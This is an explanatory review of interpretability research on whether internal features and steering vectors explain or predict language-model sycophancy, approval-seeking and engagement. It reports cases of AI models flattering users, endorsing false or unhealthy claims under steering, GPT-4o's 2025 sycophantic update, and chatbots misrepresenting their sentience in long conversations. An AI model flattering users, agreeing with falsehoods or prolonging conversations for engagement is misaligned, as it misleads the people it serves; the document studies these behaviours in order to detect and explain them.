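# Whether a language model's internal features explain and predict its outputs: user satisfaction, sycophancy and goals

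## What an internal feature is and how a map of features is made

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At every token, each of the model's layers computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, which the next layer takes as input. Nobody assigned meanings to the individual numbers, so interpretability researchers try to work out what they represent. They usually do this by studying features. A feature is a direction in the space of possible activations that researchers associate with a concept people can name, such as flattery, deception or the Golden Gate Bridge. A direction is a particular pattern of numbers, and an activation can contain more or less of it. Researchers can now find millions of these patterns, but it is harder to establish what a pattern shows about the text the model goes on to write.

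In May 2024 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a collection of millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) labelled one of them "sycophantic praise". Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or please the user at the expense of accuracy or of the user's interests. The texts that activated the feature most strongly included a toast to the emperor Nero, a servant addressing "your Czarness", and the line "Your wisdom is unquestionable". The researchers tested the feature with a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses". The model normally corrected the user, but when the researchers held the feature at five times the highest value they had recorded for it, the model wrote fawning and untruthful praise instead.

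Templeton and colleagues warned against inferring much from the sycophancy feature's existence. Broad training text contains many examples of flattery, so one should expect a model trained on it to have some direction for flattery. They also distinguished between knowing about lies, being able to lie, and actually lying. Anthropic likewise wrote in its summary for general readers that the feature means Claude could be sycophantic, but does not show that it will be. The researchers were more interested in when such features activate, but they left that question open.

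Their example texts also came from public text collections that contained no chats between users and assistants. The label is therefore based on people, many of them fictional, flattering each other, whereas an assistant's sycophancy lies in how it replies to a user. Anthropic later tested for sycophancy by checking whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly (quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, 2026). Extravagant praise of an emperor covers only part of what this test measured. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations about personal guidance, rising to 25% for those about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality.

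### Reading, steering and ablation

Researchers read a feature by measuring how closely an activation points along the feature's direction, commonly using the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose a token's activation has just two numbers, (3, 4), and the feature for flattery is the direction (1, 0). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. Dividing that by the product of the two lengths, 5 × 1, gives a cosine of 0.6. A cosine of 1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite direction.

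Steering means adding some amount of the feature to the activation while the model runs, so that the later layers compute from the changed activation. Adding twice the feature turns (3, 4) into (5, 4) and raises the cosine to 0.78. This shows what effect the feature can have on an output. Ablation means removing the feature, which here leaves (0, 4), with a cosine of 0. The researcher then checks whether the output changes, which shows whether it depended on the feature.

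Another feature, for warmth, points along (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) lies exactly along this direction, so its cosine with warmth is 1. Its cosine with flattery is still 0.6, because the two features have a cosine of 0.6 with each other. A researcher who looked only at flattery would find a sizeable reading in a token that was entirely about warmth. Activations in real models have thousands of numbers instead of two, which leaves more room to keep features apart but does not eliminate the problem.

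A strongly active feature does not necessarily have much effect on the model's output. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the unfinished sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and ablated each active feature in turn to see which ones the answer "Sacramento" depended on. Features for California and the Los Angeles Lakers were among the five most important, but they ranked only 97th and 70th by strength of activation across the prompt. Over this prompt and one other, the correlation between how active a feature was and how much its ablation changed the answer was 0.12. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and two prompts are a small sample, but the result is a good reason to distinguish how active a feature is from how much it affects the output.

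Researchers who have labelled examples can also fit a probe, a simple classifier or regression that turns an activation into a score for some property. They often grade probes and other detectors by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose two sycophantic replies score 0.6 and 0.3, and two ordinary replies score 0.4 and 0.1. The sycophantic reply scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75.

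A detector with an AUROC close to 1 can still raise many false alarms, because AUROC doesn't account for how rare the behaviour is. In Anthropic's count, 9% of conversations were sycophantic. If a detector flagged 95% of those conversations and 5% of the rest, about one flag in three would be wrong.

### Dictionaries that a network learns by itself

Anthropic found its features with a method that needs no list of concepts in advance and relies on two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis is that a network encodes concepts as directions. The superposition hypothesis is that a network stores more concepts than its activations have numbers, by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. If both are true, each number in an activation mixes many concepts, so inspecting the numbers one at a time reveals little.

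A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It takes an activation x and computes a strength for every feature in a large dictionary. This step is the encoder:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

The SAE learns eᵢ and cᵢ for each feature i, and the maximum turns every negative result into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a sum of directions dᵢ, each weighted by its strength:

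x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a feature in the sense used so far, and b is a learned constant. Training adjusts all the learned numbers so as to make this loss small, on average over many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error, which measures how far the SAE's reconstruction is from the original activation. The sum after λ penalizes every feature in use, which pushes the SAE to reconstruct each activation from only a few features. The constant λ sets the strength of this penalty. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise lower it without using fewer features, by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

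Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features had a strength above zero, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Roughly 65% of the features in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they never activated over a sample of 10 million tokens. Yet that SAE still lacked features for some things the model had clearly learned.

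The features in such a dictionary come without names, so the researchers gave Claude models texts on which a feature was active and had them write a short description of what the texts had in common. Claude 3 Opus then used such descriptions to predict how active the features would be on further texts. Its predictions were more accurate for 100 random features than for 100 random neurons (single numbers inside the network). For each of four features with straightforward meanings, Opus also rated how well about a thousand activating texts fitted the feature's description. Texts that activated the feature strongly fitted the description closely, and the fit got worse as activation weakened.

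The online commentary *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that naming a feature after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security, because most of the time that the "Golden Gate Bridge feature" is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had observed that the strongest activations affect behaviour most, so it matters most that the name fits those. This is a fair defence for steering but a weaker one for detection, since a monitor that runs on ordinary conversations will mostly pick up weak activations. Detection also requires a feature to activate reliably when its concept is present, which the researchers had trouble measuring.

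To steer the model, the researchers split the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the remainder, then changed the strength of one feature in the reconstruction and left the remainder alone. Interesting effects usually required strengths above any observed in the SAE's training text, and at extremes such as a hundred times the observed maximum, the model typically produced nonsense. The flattery about the roses came from a setting of five times the maximum. It shows that the direction is connected to flattering output, but not whether the feature has the same effect at the strengths that occur in an ordinary chat.

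### Directions built from contrasting texts

The alternative to learning a dictionary is to choose a concept first and then construct its direction. One collects texts that express the concept and texts that lack it or express its opposite, averages the activations over each set, and subtracts:

v = mean activation (concept) − mean activation (opposite)

The result is a difference-in-means vector. It contains whatever differs between the two sets, including unintended differences, because what they have in common cancels out.

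Templeton and colleagues tried this on a small scale. In seven cases where steering with an SAE feature had worked, they also built a steering vector from just one or two positive and negative examples. The vector steered about as well as the feature in two cases but failed to steer usefully in the other five, including sycophancy. They added that the simpler method might do as well or better with more examples.

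*From Stories to Features*, published in October 2026 by Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, uses far more examples for each direction. Its map covers 1,036 pairs of a concept and its antagonist, chosen for their relevance to AI safety. The pairs fall into 148 classes, one of which sets sycophancy against principled candour. What a direction captures depends as much on the antagonist as on the concept. A direction for calm against the average of many other emotions, most of them negative, would largely capture pleasant against unpleasant, whereas one for calm against anxious captures something more specific. A sentence or two of guidance defines each pair. For "genuine goal pursuit" against "reward hacking", the guidance describes one agent that works towards the intended objective and another that exploits the reward system for credit.

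Two language models wrote all the stories from that guidance. For each setup, a model invented a situation and characters, then wrote two stories about them, one for each side of the pair. Five languages, ten genres, ten setups and two writing models make 1,000 stories per side. The whole map used 2,072,000 stories and cost about $500. The researchers ran the stories through six models: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and gemma-2-9b, each in its base version and in a version tuned to follow instructions. They averaged the activations over each story, leaving out its first 50 tokens, then averaged over the stories on each side and took the difference between the two sides. All six are small open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to models of the size now in commercial use.

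A vector built from 8 stories per side already sorted unseen stories well, with a median AUROC between 0.81 and 0.93 depending on the model. But two vectors for the same pair, built from different sets of 8 stories, had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 500 stories per side, the similarity rose to at least 0.994. A direction can therefore classify well while still depending heavily on which stories were used to build it. This may partly explain why Anthropic's vectors from one or two examples steered so poorly, though the models and texts were different.

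### How far the map has been checked

The researchers also tested the vectors on kinds of story they had not used to construct them. The median AUROC was 0.997 to 0.999 for a left-out language, 0.999 to 1.000 for a left-out genre, and 0.993 to 0.998 for stories by the other writing model.

An appendix to the same paper makes these near-perfect figures much less impressive. Scherbakov and colleagues sorted the English stories using only counts of single words and two-word phrases, without running any model, and got a median AUROC of 0.986. The word "sorry" appeared in 39 of the 200 stories about admitting an error and in none of the stories about hiding one. So a high score on held-out stories does not show that a vector has captured a concept rather than its vocabulary.

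To test how much the vectors depended on such words, the researchers took ten pairs, replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side with neutral nouns such as "thing" and "place", and rebuilt the vectors in Qwen3-8B. Eight of the ten new vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals. The figure was 0.97 for "excessive validation", the pair closest to sycophancy, but only 0.78 for a pair on utilitarian reasoning. This is evidence against the idea that each direction depends on a handful of giveaway words. The directions could still depend on vocabulary spread over hundreds of words, because masking sixty leaves the rest in place.

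Existing text is a better test than text written for the purpose. The team collected 128,000 real exchanges between users and chatbots and as many passages from the web. For each side of each pair, they selected the 128 texts with the strongest readings. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, then judged whether the short spans where the reading peaked expressed the concept. It confirmed at least one example for every pair in every model family, and at least 16 for nearly all pairs. Between 49% and 54% of the selected texts contained a confirmed span.

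The features therefore detect their concepts in natural text. But the selected texts were roughly the top-ranked 0.1%, and in about half of them the judge found no clear instance of the concept at the marked spots. The test also counted only hits among these texts, so it doesn't estimate how many genuine instances a feature missed and can't replace an AUROC on natural conversations.

For steering, the team drafted prompts that touched on each pair's theme without favouring either side, and kept 24 for each of 1,035 pairs. They added the vector at every token of the reply in each of the middle layers, scaled to a tenth, a quarter or half of the typical length of an activation. The judge model gave each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, staying on the prompt's topic and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three, or zero if any of them is zero.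 The average steering score at the best setting was 1.24 for Qwen3-8B, 1.27 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.18 for gemma-2-9b. A reply with scores of 1, 1 and 2 would have a steering score of 1.2.

In one of their examples, similar to the one about roses, a user reported staying up all night and skipping breakfast to finish a science project, and asked whether that was a smart, healthy choice. Qwen3-8B normally said it was not, but said it was when the researchers added the vector for people-pleasing. Strong steering also damaged the models' replies. When the researchers pushed Qwen3-8B towards the antagonist side at full strength, 47% of its replies became badly repetitive, compared with 19% for Llama and 2% for gemma.

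Scherbakov and colleagues note that a large reading for one feature may come from a nearby or correlated direction, as in the toy example with flattery and warmth. This limit affects every reading taken with the map, including those in their own study of coding agents. Their measurements show how close real features can be. In Qwen3-8B, the vector for warmth against coldness has a cosine of 0.943 with the one for empathy against indifference, so an activation that pointed exactly along empathy would give a reading of 0.943 on warmth.

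Much of this overlap comes from six shared directions, which account for about two thirds of the squared length of a typical vector in the map. The largest runs roughly from good to bad, with earning trust at one end and exploitation at the other. The researchers found that each of the 1,036 vectors differs from its nearest neighbour by more than the noise in its construction, so the directions are distinct. But a high reading on any one of them can largely reflect the general tone of the text, and they recommend treating such readings as evidence for a concept and as a source of hypotheses.

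### Five claims about one feature

The statement that a model "has a sycophancy feature" can stand for five different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

- The model represents the concept: some direction in its activations varies with the presence of flattery in a text. The strongest examples of Anthropic's 2024 feature support this.
- The feature detects the behaviour: its reading is higher when the model's own reply is sycophantic than when it is not, in conversations that played no part in building it. Stories about flatterers and toasts to emperors cannot establish that.
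- The feature causes the behaviour: changing it changes how sycophantic the replies are. The roses experiment shows that a very large increase is enough to produce flattery. Whether everyday sycophancy depends on the feature is a question for ablation.
- The feature explains a given output: it was part of what made this particular reply come out as it did, and someone who knows about it can tell better how the reply would have changed if the user had written something else.
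- The feature predicts the next output: from readings taken before the model replies, a forecaster can tell what it will do, and can do so better than someone who has seen only the text of the conversation.

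## What a feature for user satisfaction or engagement could represent

Before researchers can test any of these five claims, they have to decide which concept the feature stands for, and a short label often leaves that open. Suppose they find a direction that responds to texts about pleased customers, and they label it "user satisfaction". The label could stand for at least four things:

- a topic: the text is about people being pleased or satisfied
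- a mood: how the person talking to the model currently feels
- a forecast: how well that person, or a typical rater, would rate a given reply
- a goal: the model picks one reply over another because it would win approval

A feature for user satisfaction would justify saying that the model tries to please its users only if it represented that goal. It could instead represent satisfaction as a topic, which need not involve the user. It could also represent the user's mood or a prediction of a bad rating, without either affecting what the model claims. Similarly, a doctor who can tell that a patient is anxious and won't welcome the diagnosis may still give the correct one.

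Satisfaction depends on whether people got what they needed, as *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) points out, so it differs from cheerfulness. People also don't always write what they feel. A direction built from cheerful and gloomy texts could therefore give a high reading for a polite user whose problem is still unsolved.

Three requests show how the readings come apart. A hotel manager asks for a summary of a guest satisfaction survey. A novelist asks for a scene in which a courtier flatters a king. A cheerful user writes that she loves learning about Australia and its capital, Sydney. (The capital is Canberra.)

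| If the feature is | Hotel survey | Courtier | Cheerful user who is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| a topic | high throughout | high in the courtier's lines | low |
| a mood | depends on the manager, not the guests | depends on the novelist, not the king | high |
| a forecast | high for a summary the manager would like | high for a scene the novelist would like | higher for agreement than for correction, if she dislikes being corrected |
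| a goal | favours the summary the manager would like, perhaps without the complaints | favours the scene the novelist would like, however the courtier behaves | favours agreeing about Sydney |

The topic is enough to explain a high reading on the survey or the courtier's speech. The same is true of the toasts and compliments that most strongly activated Anthropic's "sycophantic praise" feature. The cheerful user's message is more informative because it is not about satisfaction. But she is in a good mood and would probably like to hear that she is right, so a high reading while the model agrees with her could reflect her mood, a prediction that she will be pleased, or a goal of pleasing her.

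### Experiments that tell the readings apart

Researchers can distinguish a topic feature from a mood feature by varying the subject of a message and the user's mood independently. For example, cheerful and annoyed managers would ask for the survey summary, and cheerful and annoyed users would ask about plumbing. A topic feature should activate on the survey requests regardless of mood, while a mood feature should vary with the user's mood on both subjects.

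In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) kept the subject fixed by recording each of 353 tasks in four synthetic-speech versions, which combined neutral or frustrated wording with a neutral or frustrated voice. They trained probes on two open models to tell the frustrated voice from the neutral one when the words were the same. In the part of each model that processes sound, the probes ranked the two recordings correctly 67% and 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At the position where the model begins its answer, the figures fell to 61% and 54%, and the 54% was not clearly better than chance. These models therefore represent something about the speaker's state, but the signal is weak, especially by the start of the answer.

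*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) reports that the emotion in a user's prompt stays detectable in the model's activations for hundreds of tokens of the reply. This signal could be an estimate of the user's mood, or it could arise because the reply keeps discussing whatever made the user sad. Distinguishing the two requires varying the user's mood while keeping the subject fixed.

When the wording in the recordings was frustrated, the eight models that Luo and colleagues tested reported frustration in 40% to 75% of clips, but the accuracy of their answers changed by less than 4 percentage points. A model can therefore register that a user is annoyed and still answer about as accurately. To test whether the feature represents the user's mood or a goal, researchers could ablate it and check whether the model can still name the mood and still agrees with the user about Sydney. If it can no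 longer name the mood but still agrees, the feature looks like an estimate of mood. If it names the mood correctly but now corrects her, the feature is a better candidate for a goal.

A cheerful user's mood is the same whichever reply the model is about to give, but a forecast of her satisfaction should differ between a draft that agrees with her and one that corrects her. Conversely, when an irritable user asks for brutal criticism of his essay, his mood is low but the forecast for a harsh reply should be high.

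To tell whether a feature represents satisfaction as a topic or a forecast of the user's satisfaction, one needs two replies on the same subject that people like to different degrees. Two summaries of a satisfaction survey are equally about satisfaction, but the manager who reads them may much prefer one. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) used pairs of replies to the same conversation, in which a person had marked the one they preferred. A linear probe on the activations of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a small model that passes each token through its layers four times, picked the preferred reply in 61.5% of 8,000 pairs it had not been trained on. A small nonlinear network reached 64.9%, while always choosing the longer reply gave 51.8%.

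The activations therefore contain a little information about what people prefer. An earlier version of Kirin's paper reported 95.2% accuracy, but its test always put the preferred reply first. The network had mostly learned to favour the first reply. In a rerun, swapping the two replies cut its accuracy from 94.9% to 19.2%. The corrected figures also come from finished replies, so they don't show that the model predicts a rating while it writes.

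A feature that seems to predict a user's reaction may instead detect the form of the reply. Nagilla (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, trained an SAE on solutions selected by their reward, and some of its features separated good solutions from bad ones. Length, a properly closed block of reasoning and a boxed final answer also separated them, with a combined AUROC of 0.70. Of the good solutions, 99% had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones. The features had mostly picked up whether the solution was complete.

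Researchers have to steer a feature to tell whether it represents user satisfaction as a topic or as a goal. Steering a topic feature upwards should make the model talk about satisfied people, while steering a goal feature upwards should make it less likely to correct the user, whatever the subject. High correlations are a poor substitute for this test. One developer fine-tuned Gemma 4 E4B, an open model from Google, on replies that matched personality scores in the system prompt, such as 0.90 for neuroticism. Several SAE features had correlations of around 0.9 with the neuroticism score across ten settings. However, they appeared to be responding to numerals rather than personality, and steering them had little or no reliable effect on the replies.

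A vector built from contrasting prompts for high and low neuroticism did change the replies. The developer ranked the dictionary's features by how closely they aligned with this vector. The top 32 included 11 of the features that distinguished anxious from calm language and none of the numeral features. However, across 90 replies, the score in the prompt had a correlation of −0.015 with how neurotic the reply was. The model was hardly following the number, so there was little reason to expect the features that respond to the number to control how neurotic the replies were. The case is better evidence that the label was wrong than that the control failed.

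If researchers look for satisfaction features by choosing those that rise with a survey's average score, they may instead find features that represent high numbers. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found a related problem in Gemma 2 models. Even when they looked relevant, features that mainly respond to a concept in the input were much less effective for steering than features with a clear effect on the output.

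A forecast and a goal are the hardest to tell apart, because a system that pursues approval also has to predict what will win it. Researchers could change the forecast and see whether the model's choice of reply changes too. For example, they could tell the model that this user gives top ratings to people who correct her. The forecast should then favour correcting her. If the model still agrees with her about Sydney, something other than the forecast is selecting its replies.

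The closest evidence is about whether answers are correct, not whether users approve of them. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a probe to predict whether a model's answer would be correct before the model had written any of it. The probe needed fewer than 1% of the numbers in an activation, which the researchers call value neurons. They then set the top 1% in the second layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to zero. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to 37.0%, whereas zeroing the same number of random neurons resulted in 77.0%. On two tests of factual recall, accuracy changed by less than 4 points.

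The model clearly depended on these numbers to do mathematics, but it may not have used them as a forecast. Zeroing them would have had the same effect if they carried something else the reasoning needs. Xu and colleagues call their interventions preliminary and note that the selected neurons may overlap with unusually large activations. To show that the model has a goal, researchers would have to find that raising the forecast for one answer makes the model prefer that answer.

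### From training on approval to seeking approval

People often skip these experiments and reason from how developers train models. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The developer trained the model on people's approval.
2. The model has a feature for approval.
3. The training created this feature or put it to use, and the feature makes the replies agreeable.
4. A model whose replies depend on such a feature is seeking approval.

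OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o is the best-documented support for the premise about training. The company finished releasing an update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, in reinforcement learning, the company has a model write replies, scores them with several reward signals, and updates the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

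Besides the buttons, the update included changes to memory and to the freshness of the data, and each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback sometimes favours more agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight.

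OpenAI trained GPT-4o on user approval, but approval was one of several signals, and another had been countering sycophancy. The company's account doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It describes a change in behaviour, which could have happened without the model representing approval at all. Reinforcement learning can make highly rated replies more likely without teaching the model what the rating measures.

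A model could learn a feature for approval from ordinary training text without any feedback, as it could for flattery. The premise that the model has such a feature is therefore easy to satisfy and supports only weak conclusions. If the feature represents only the topic of approval, it has no bearing on how the model treats its users.

### What feedback training leaves in the activations

*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, 2024) examines whether training on feedback leaves a representation of that feedback in the model. The researchers trained three small models, of 70 to 160 million parameters, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The reward came from a list of words that people had rated from −4 to +4. Using sets of sentences such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful", the researchers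 then measured how far the activations on the positive and negative words were from those on the neutral word. They trained a regression on SAE outputs to predict this distance.

If the models had learned the word list accurately, the regression's predictions should have ranked the words in the same order as the list. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.04, 0.09 and 0.02 for the three models. But the predictions had the right sign for 76% to 82% of the positive words and 84% to 92% of the negative ones. When the researchers ablated features that GPT-4 had picked out because they seemed relevant to the task, the average reward fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, and stayed at 1.43 in the third.

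Marks and colleagues got much stronger results on a simpler test. They trained four models on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, then used probes to classify texts as positive or negative by the standard of that training. The probes were at least 99.8% accurate for every model. But the positive and negative texts were rewrites that differed in how toxic, dangerous or biased they were, so a probe could tell them apart by content alone. Fitting the same probe to each model as it was before the feedback training would better test whether the training had added anything. In the film-review task, the reward was for positive words, so even a perfect result would not have shown that the models represented a person's approval.

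Feedback training may instead connect an existing feature to a new behaviour. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) studied addressivity, a model's representation of being addressed by someone, in base models and in versions further trained as assistants. Both had features for it, which a search only for features labelled "approval" would have missed. Strengthening these features made the assistants more sycophantic and weakening them made the assistants less so, but steering them in the base models often failed to have the intended effect. Steering random features at the same strength had no such effect.

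### Does approval-seeking drive sycophancy?

The best evidence on whether approval features make replies agreeable comes from work on emotions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Steering the model towards positive emotions such as happy, loving and calm made it more sycophantic, and suppressing them made it less sycophantic but harsher. The directions track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, so a high reading for "happy" may reflect the emotion of a character in a story.

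These emotions are arranged similarly in Claude and in two small open models. In Claude, the direction along which the emotion vectors differ most correlated at 0.81 with how pleasant each emotion is. *Emotion Vectors in Open-Source LLMs* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 in the open models.

Other researchers then tested the obvious explanation that positive emotions overlap with a desire for approval, and that this desire causes the sycophancy. They used larger open models, Qwen 2.5-32B-Instruct and Gemma 3 27B IT, and built each emotion vector from 600 short stories. One direction averaged the vectors for happy, loving and proud. Another, which they called compliance, averaged those for approval-seeking, validation-seeking and people-pleasing. The 100 test prompts contained delusional claims, bad business ideas, faulty code and similar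 material, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each reply endorsed the user's claim.

Without steering, about 20% of Qwen's replies and 17% of Gemma's were sycophantic. Steering towards compliance raised this to about 80% and 62%. These results fit the idea that approval-seeking drives sycophancy, but the compliance direction also pointed towards positive emotion, with a similarity of 0.74 in Qwen and 0.72 in Gemma. The researchers therefore removed the part it shared with positive emotion.

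For example, let positive emotion be the direction (1, 0) and compliance the direction (0.74, 0.67), which has a length of about 1 and a cosine of 0.74 with positive emotion. Subtracting the part of compliance that lies along positive emotion leaves (0, 0.67), which the researchers would rescale to (0, 1) before steering. The subtraction removes 0.74², or 55%, of the vector's squared length.

When they removed the part of compliance that overlaps with positive emotion and steered with the rest, sycophancy fell instead of rising, while the replies stayed warm. Steering with positive emotion after removing its overlap with compliance still raised sycophancy in both models. The increase therefore seems to come from what compliance shares with happiness, love and pride, not from what is specific to seeking approval. The same overlap may explain some of the effect of Scherbakov and colleagues'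 people-pleasing vector, which led Qwen3-8B to endorse a sleepless night and a skipped breakfast.

This counts against the simple explanation, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears. In Qwen, sycophancy fell only from a baseline of about 20% to about 18%, which is weak evidence from only 100 prompts. The disappearance of the increase is the stronger finding. However, the remaining direction may no longer represent approval-seeking, because being approved of is pleasant and the pleasant part has been removed. The researchers also note that ordinary sycophancy may not depend on the directions they added.

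Steering experiments also need to check that the measured change is a change in sycophancy. A model that has only become more likely to choose "Agree" will score as more sycophantic on a multiple-choice test. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes a control for this that repeats the test with the options in reverse order, and another that injects random directions of the same size.

Even if a clean approval feature were found, and ablating it made a model less sycophantic, this would not show that the model seeks approval. The model might have acquired a habit of agreeing, which the feature helps produce. A habit and a goal lead to the same reply in most conversations, but when the user is known to reward disagreement, a model that seeks approval should start to disagree, while one with the habit should keep agreeing. There may also be several kinds of sycophancy, and a goal could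 cause one of them but not the others.

### Features inside a reward model

Many developers turn people's preferences into rewards by means of a reward model. This is a separate network, trained on people's choices between replies, that scores new replies during reinforcement learning. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built one whose scores are easy to take apart. An SAE computes the strengths of its features at the last token of a reply, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

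r = Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ(x)

If a flattery feature has a strength of 3 and a weight of 0.5, it adds 1.5 to the reward. A developer who doesn't want to reward flattery can lower the weight without changing the scores of replies that contain no flattery. The features that Zhang and colleagues describe as matching human preferences include one for calculations and programming and another for ethical considerations.

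A large positive weight on flattery would be good evidence for the premise about training, and more precise than a company's recollection of what went wrong. It would not be direct evidence about the model that the reward trains, which has its own activations and is affected by the reward only through a score for each reply. That model might learn to flatter people through features for warmth or agreement, or it might never learn to flatter because it rarely produced flattering replies for training to reinforce. Researchers have deliberately trained one model to aim for high scores from its reward model, but ordinary training may not have the same result.

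The evidence has to come from the trained model's own activations. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) compares these activations across pairs of replies and reports that their similarity in the deeper layers is closely related to people's preferences and to reward scores. This supports the idea that the trained model represents something about preferred replies, but that could equally be a goal, a forecast of what people will prefer, or the quality of the reply. A more direct experiment would be to train two copies of a model with rewards that differ only in the weight on flattery, then compare which features changed.

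### Engagement

Engagement is how much and how long people use a chatbot, and it doesn't always rise with satisfaction. A user who gets the right answer immediately may say thanks and leave, while someone with a stubborn problem may send twenty more messages. A feature for engagement could represent a topic (a report on app usage), a state of the user (absorbed in the conversation), a forecast (how many more messages will follow) or a goal (keeping the user talking). Literature searches have found no direct test of such a feature.

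The closest evidence comes from transcripts. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) labelled messages from people who had often used chatbots heavily, some exchanging tens of thousands of messages within months, and predicted how many messages would follow each labelled one, allowing for its position in the conversation. After the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience also preceded longer conversations. The romance may have kept people talking, or people already attached to the chatbot may have been more likely to have romantic conversations, and neither explanation requires the model to represent engagement.

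Developers can also favour engagement without rewarding it during training. OpenAI lists usage patterns among the measures it collects when it tests a new model on a small number of users. Positive results from such a test contributed to its decision to release the GPT-4o update. If a company repeatedly releases whichever candidate people use most, its models could become more engaging even if none of them predicts how long a conversation will last.

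A direct test could start with a probe that uses activations from before the model replies to predict how many messages remain in the conversation. The probe would have to outperform a baseline predictor that sees the same conversation but not the activations. Researchers could then ablate the probe's direction in conversations where the user's question already had a complete answer. If the model then added follow-up questions or invitations to continue less often, and its answers were otherwise as good, the direction would be a reasonable candidate for something that prolongs conversations.

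## Whether sycophancy is one thing inside a model

So far, "sycophancy" has meant flattering a user about a slogan, agreeing that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and approving a plan to skip sleep and breakfast. Researchers who look for "the sycophancy feature" assume that these behaviours have a common cause inside the model. If they don't, suppressing a feature for flattery could leave the model just as likely to repeat a user's mistakes.

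### Agreement and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three behaviours. Let c be the user's claim, y the model's answer and y* the correct answer.

- Sycophantic agreement: the model repeats a false claim (y = c, but c ≠ y*).
- Genuine agreement: the model repeats a true claim (y = c = y*).
- Sycophantic praise: the reply contains exaggerated praise of the user, whether or not the claim is true.

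The wording of a reply is not enough to determine which kinds of sycophancy it contains. If a mathematics professor writes that she believes 18 − 12 is 5, and the model replies, "You are brilliant. I agree," the reply is both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise. If she had written 6, the agreement would be genuine, but the praise would still be sycophantic because the subtraction is too easy to merit it.

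A model that repeats a false claim may simply not know the answer. The researchers therefore kept only questions that the model answered correctly in at least 80% of 50 attempts, under several wordings, when nobody stated an opinion. They used arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple facts, and paired true and false claims with replies that did or did not contain praise. Some replies contained phrases that resemble praise but aren't fawning, such as "perfectly adequate", so that a direction for praise could not rely on a few adjectives.

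They then computed a difference-in-means direction for each behaviour from activations at the end of the reply. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. These layers represented whether the reply agreed with the user, but barely distinguished true claims from false ones. The similarity fell to about 0.6 by layer 20 and 0.07 by layer 25, then rose moderately from layer 35. The praise direction's similarity to both agreement directions stayed below 0.2 in every layer. Four other open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern.

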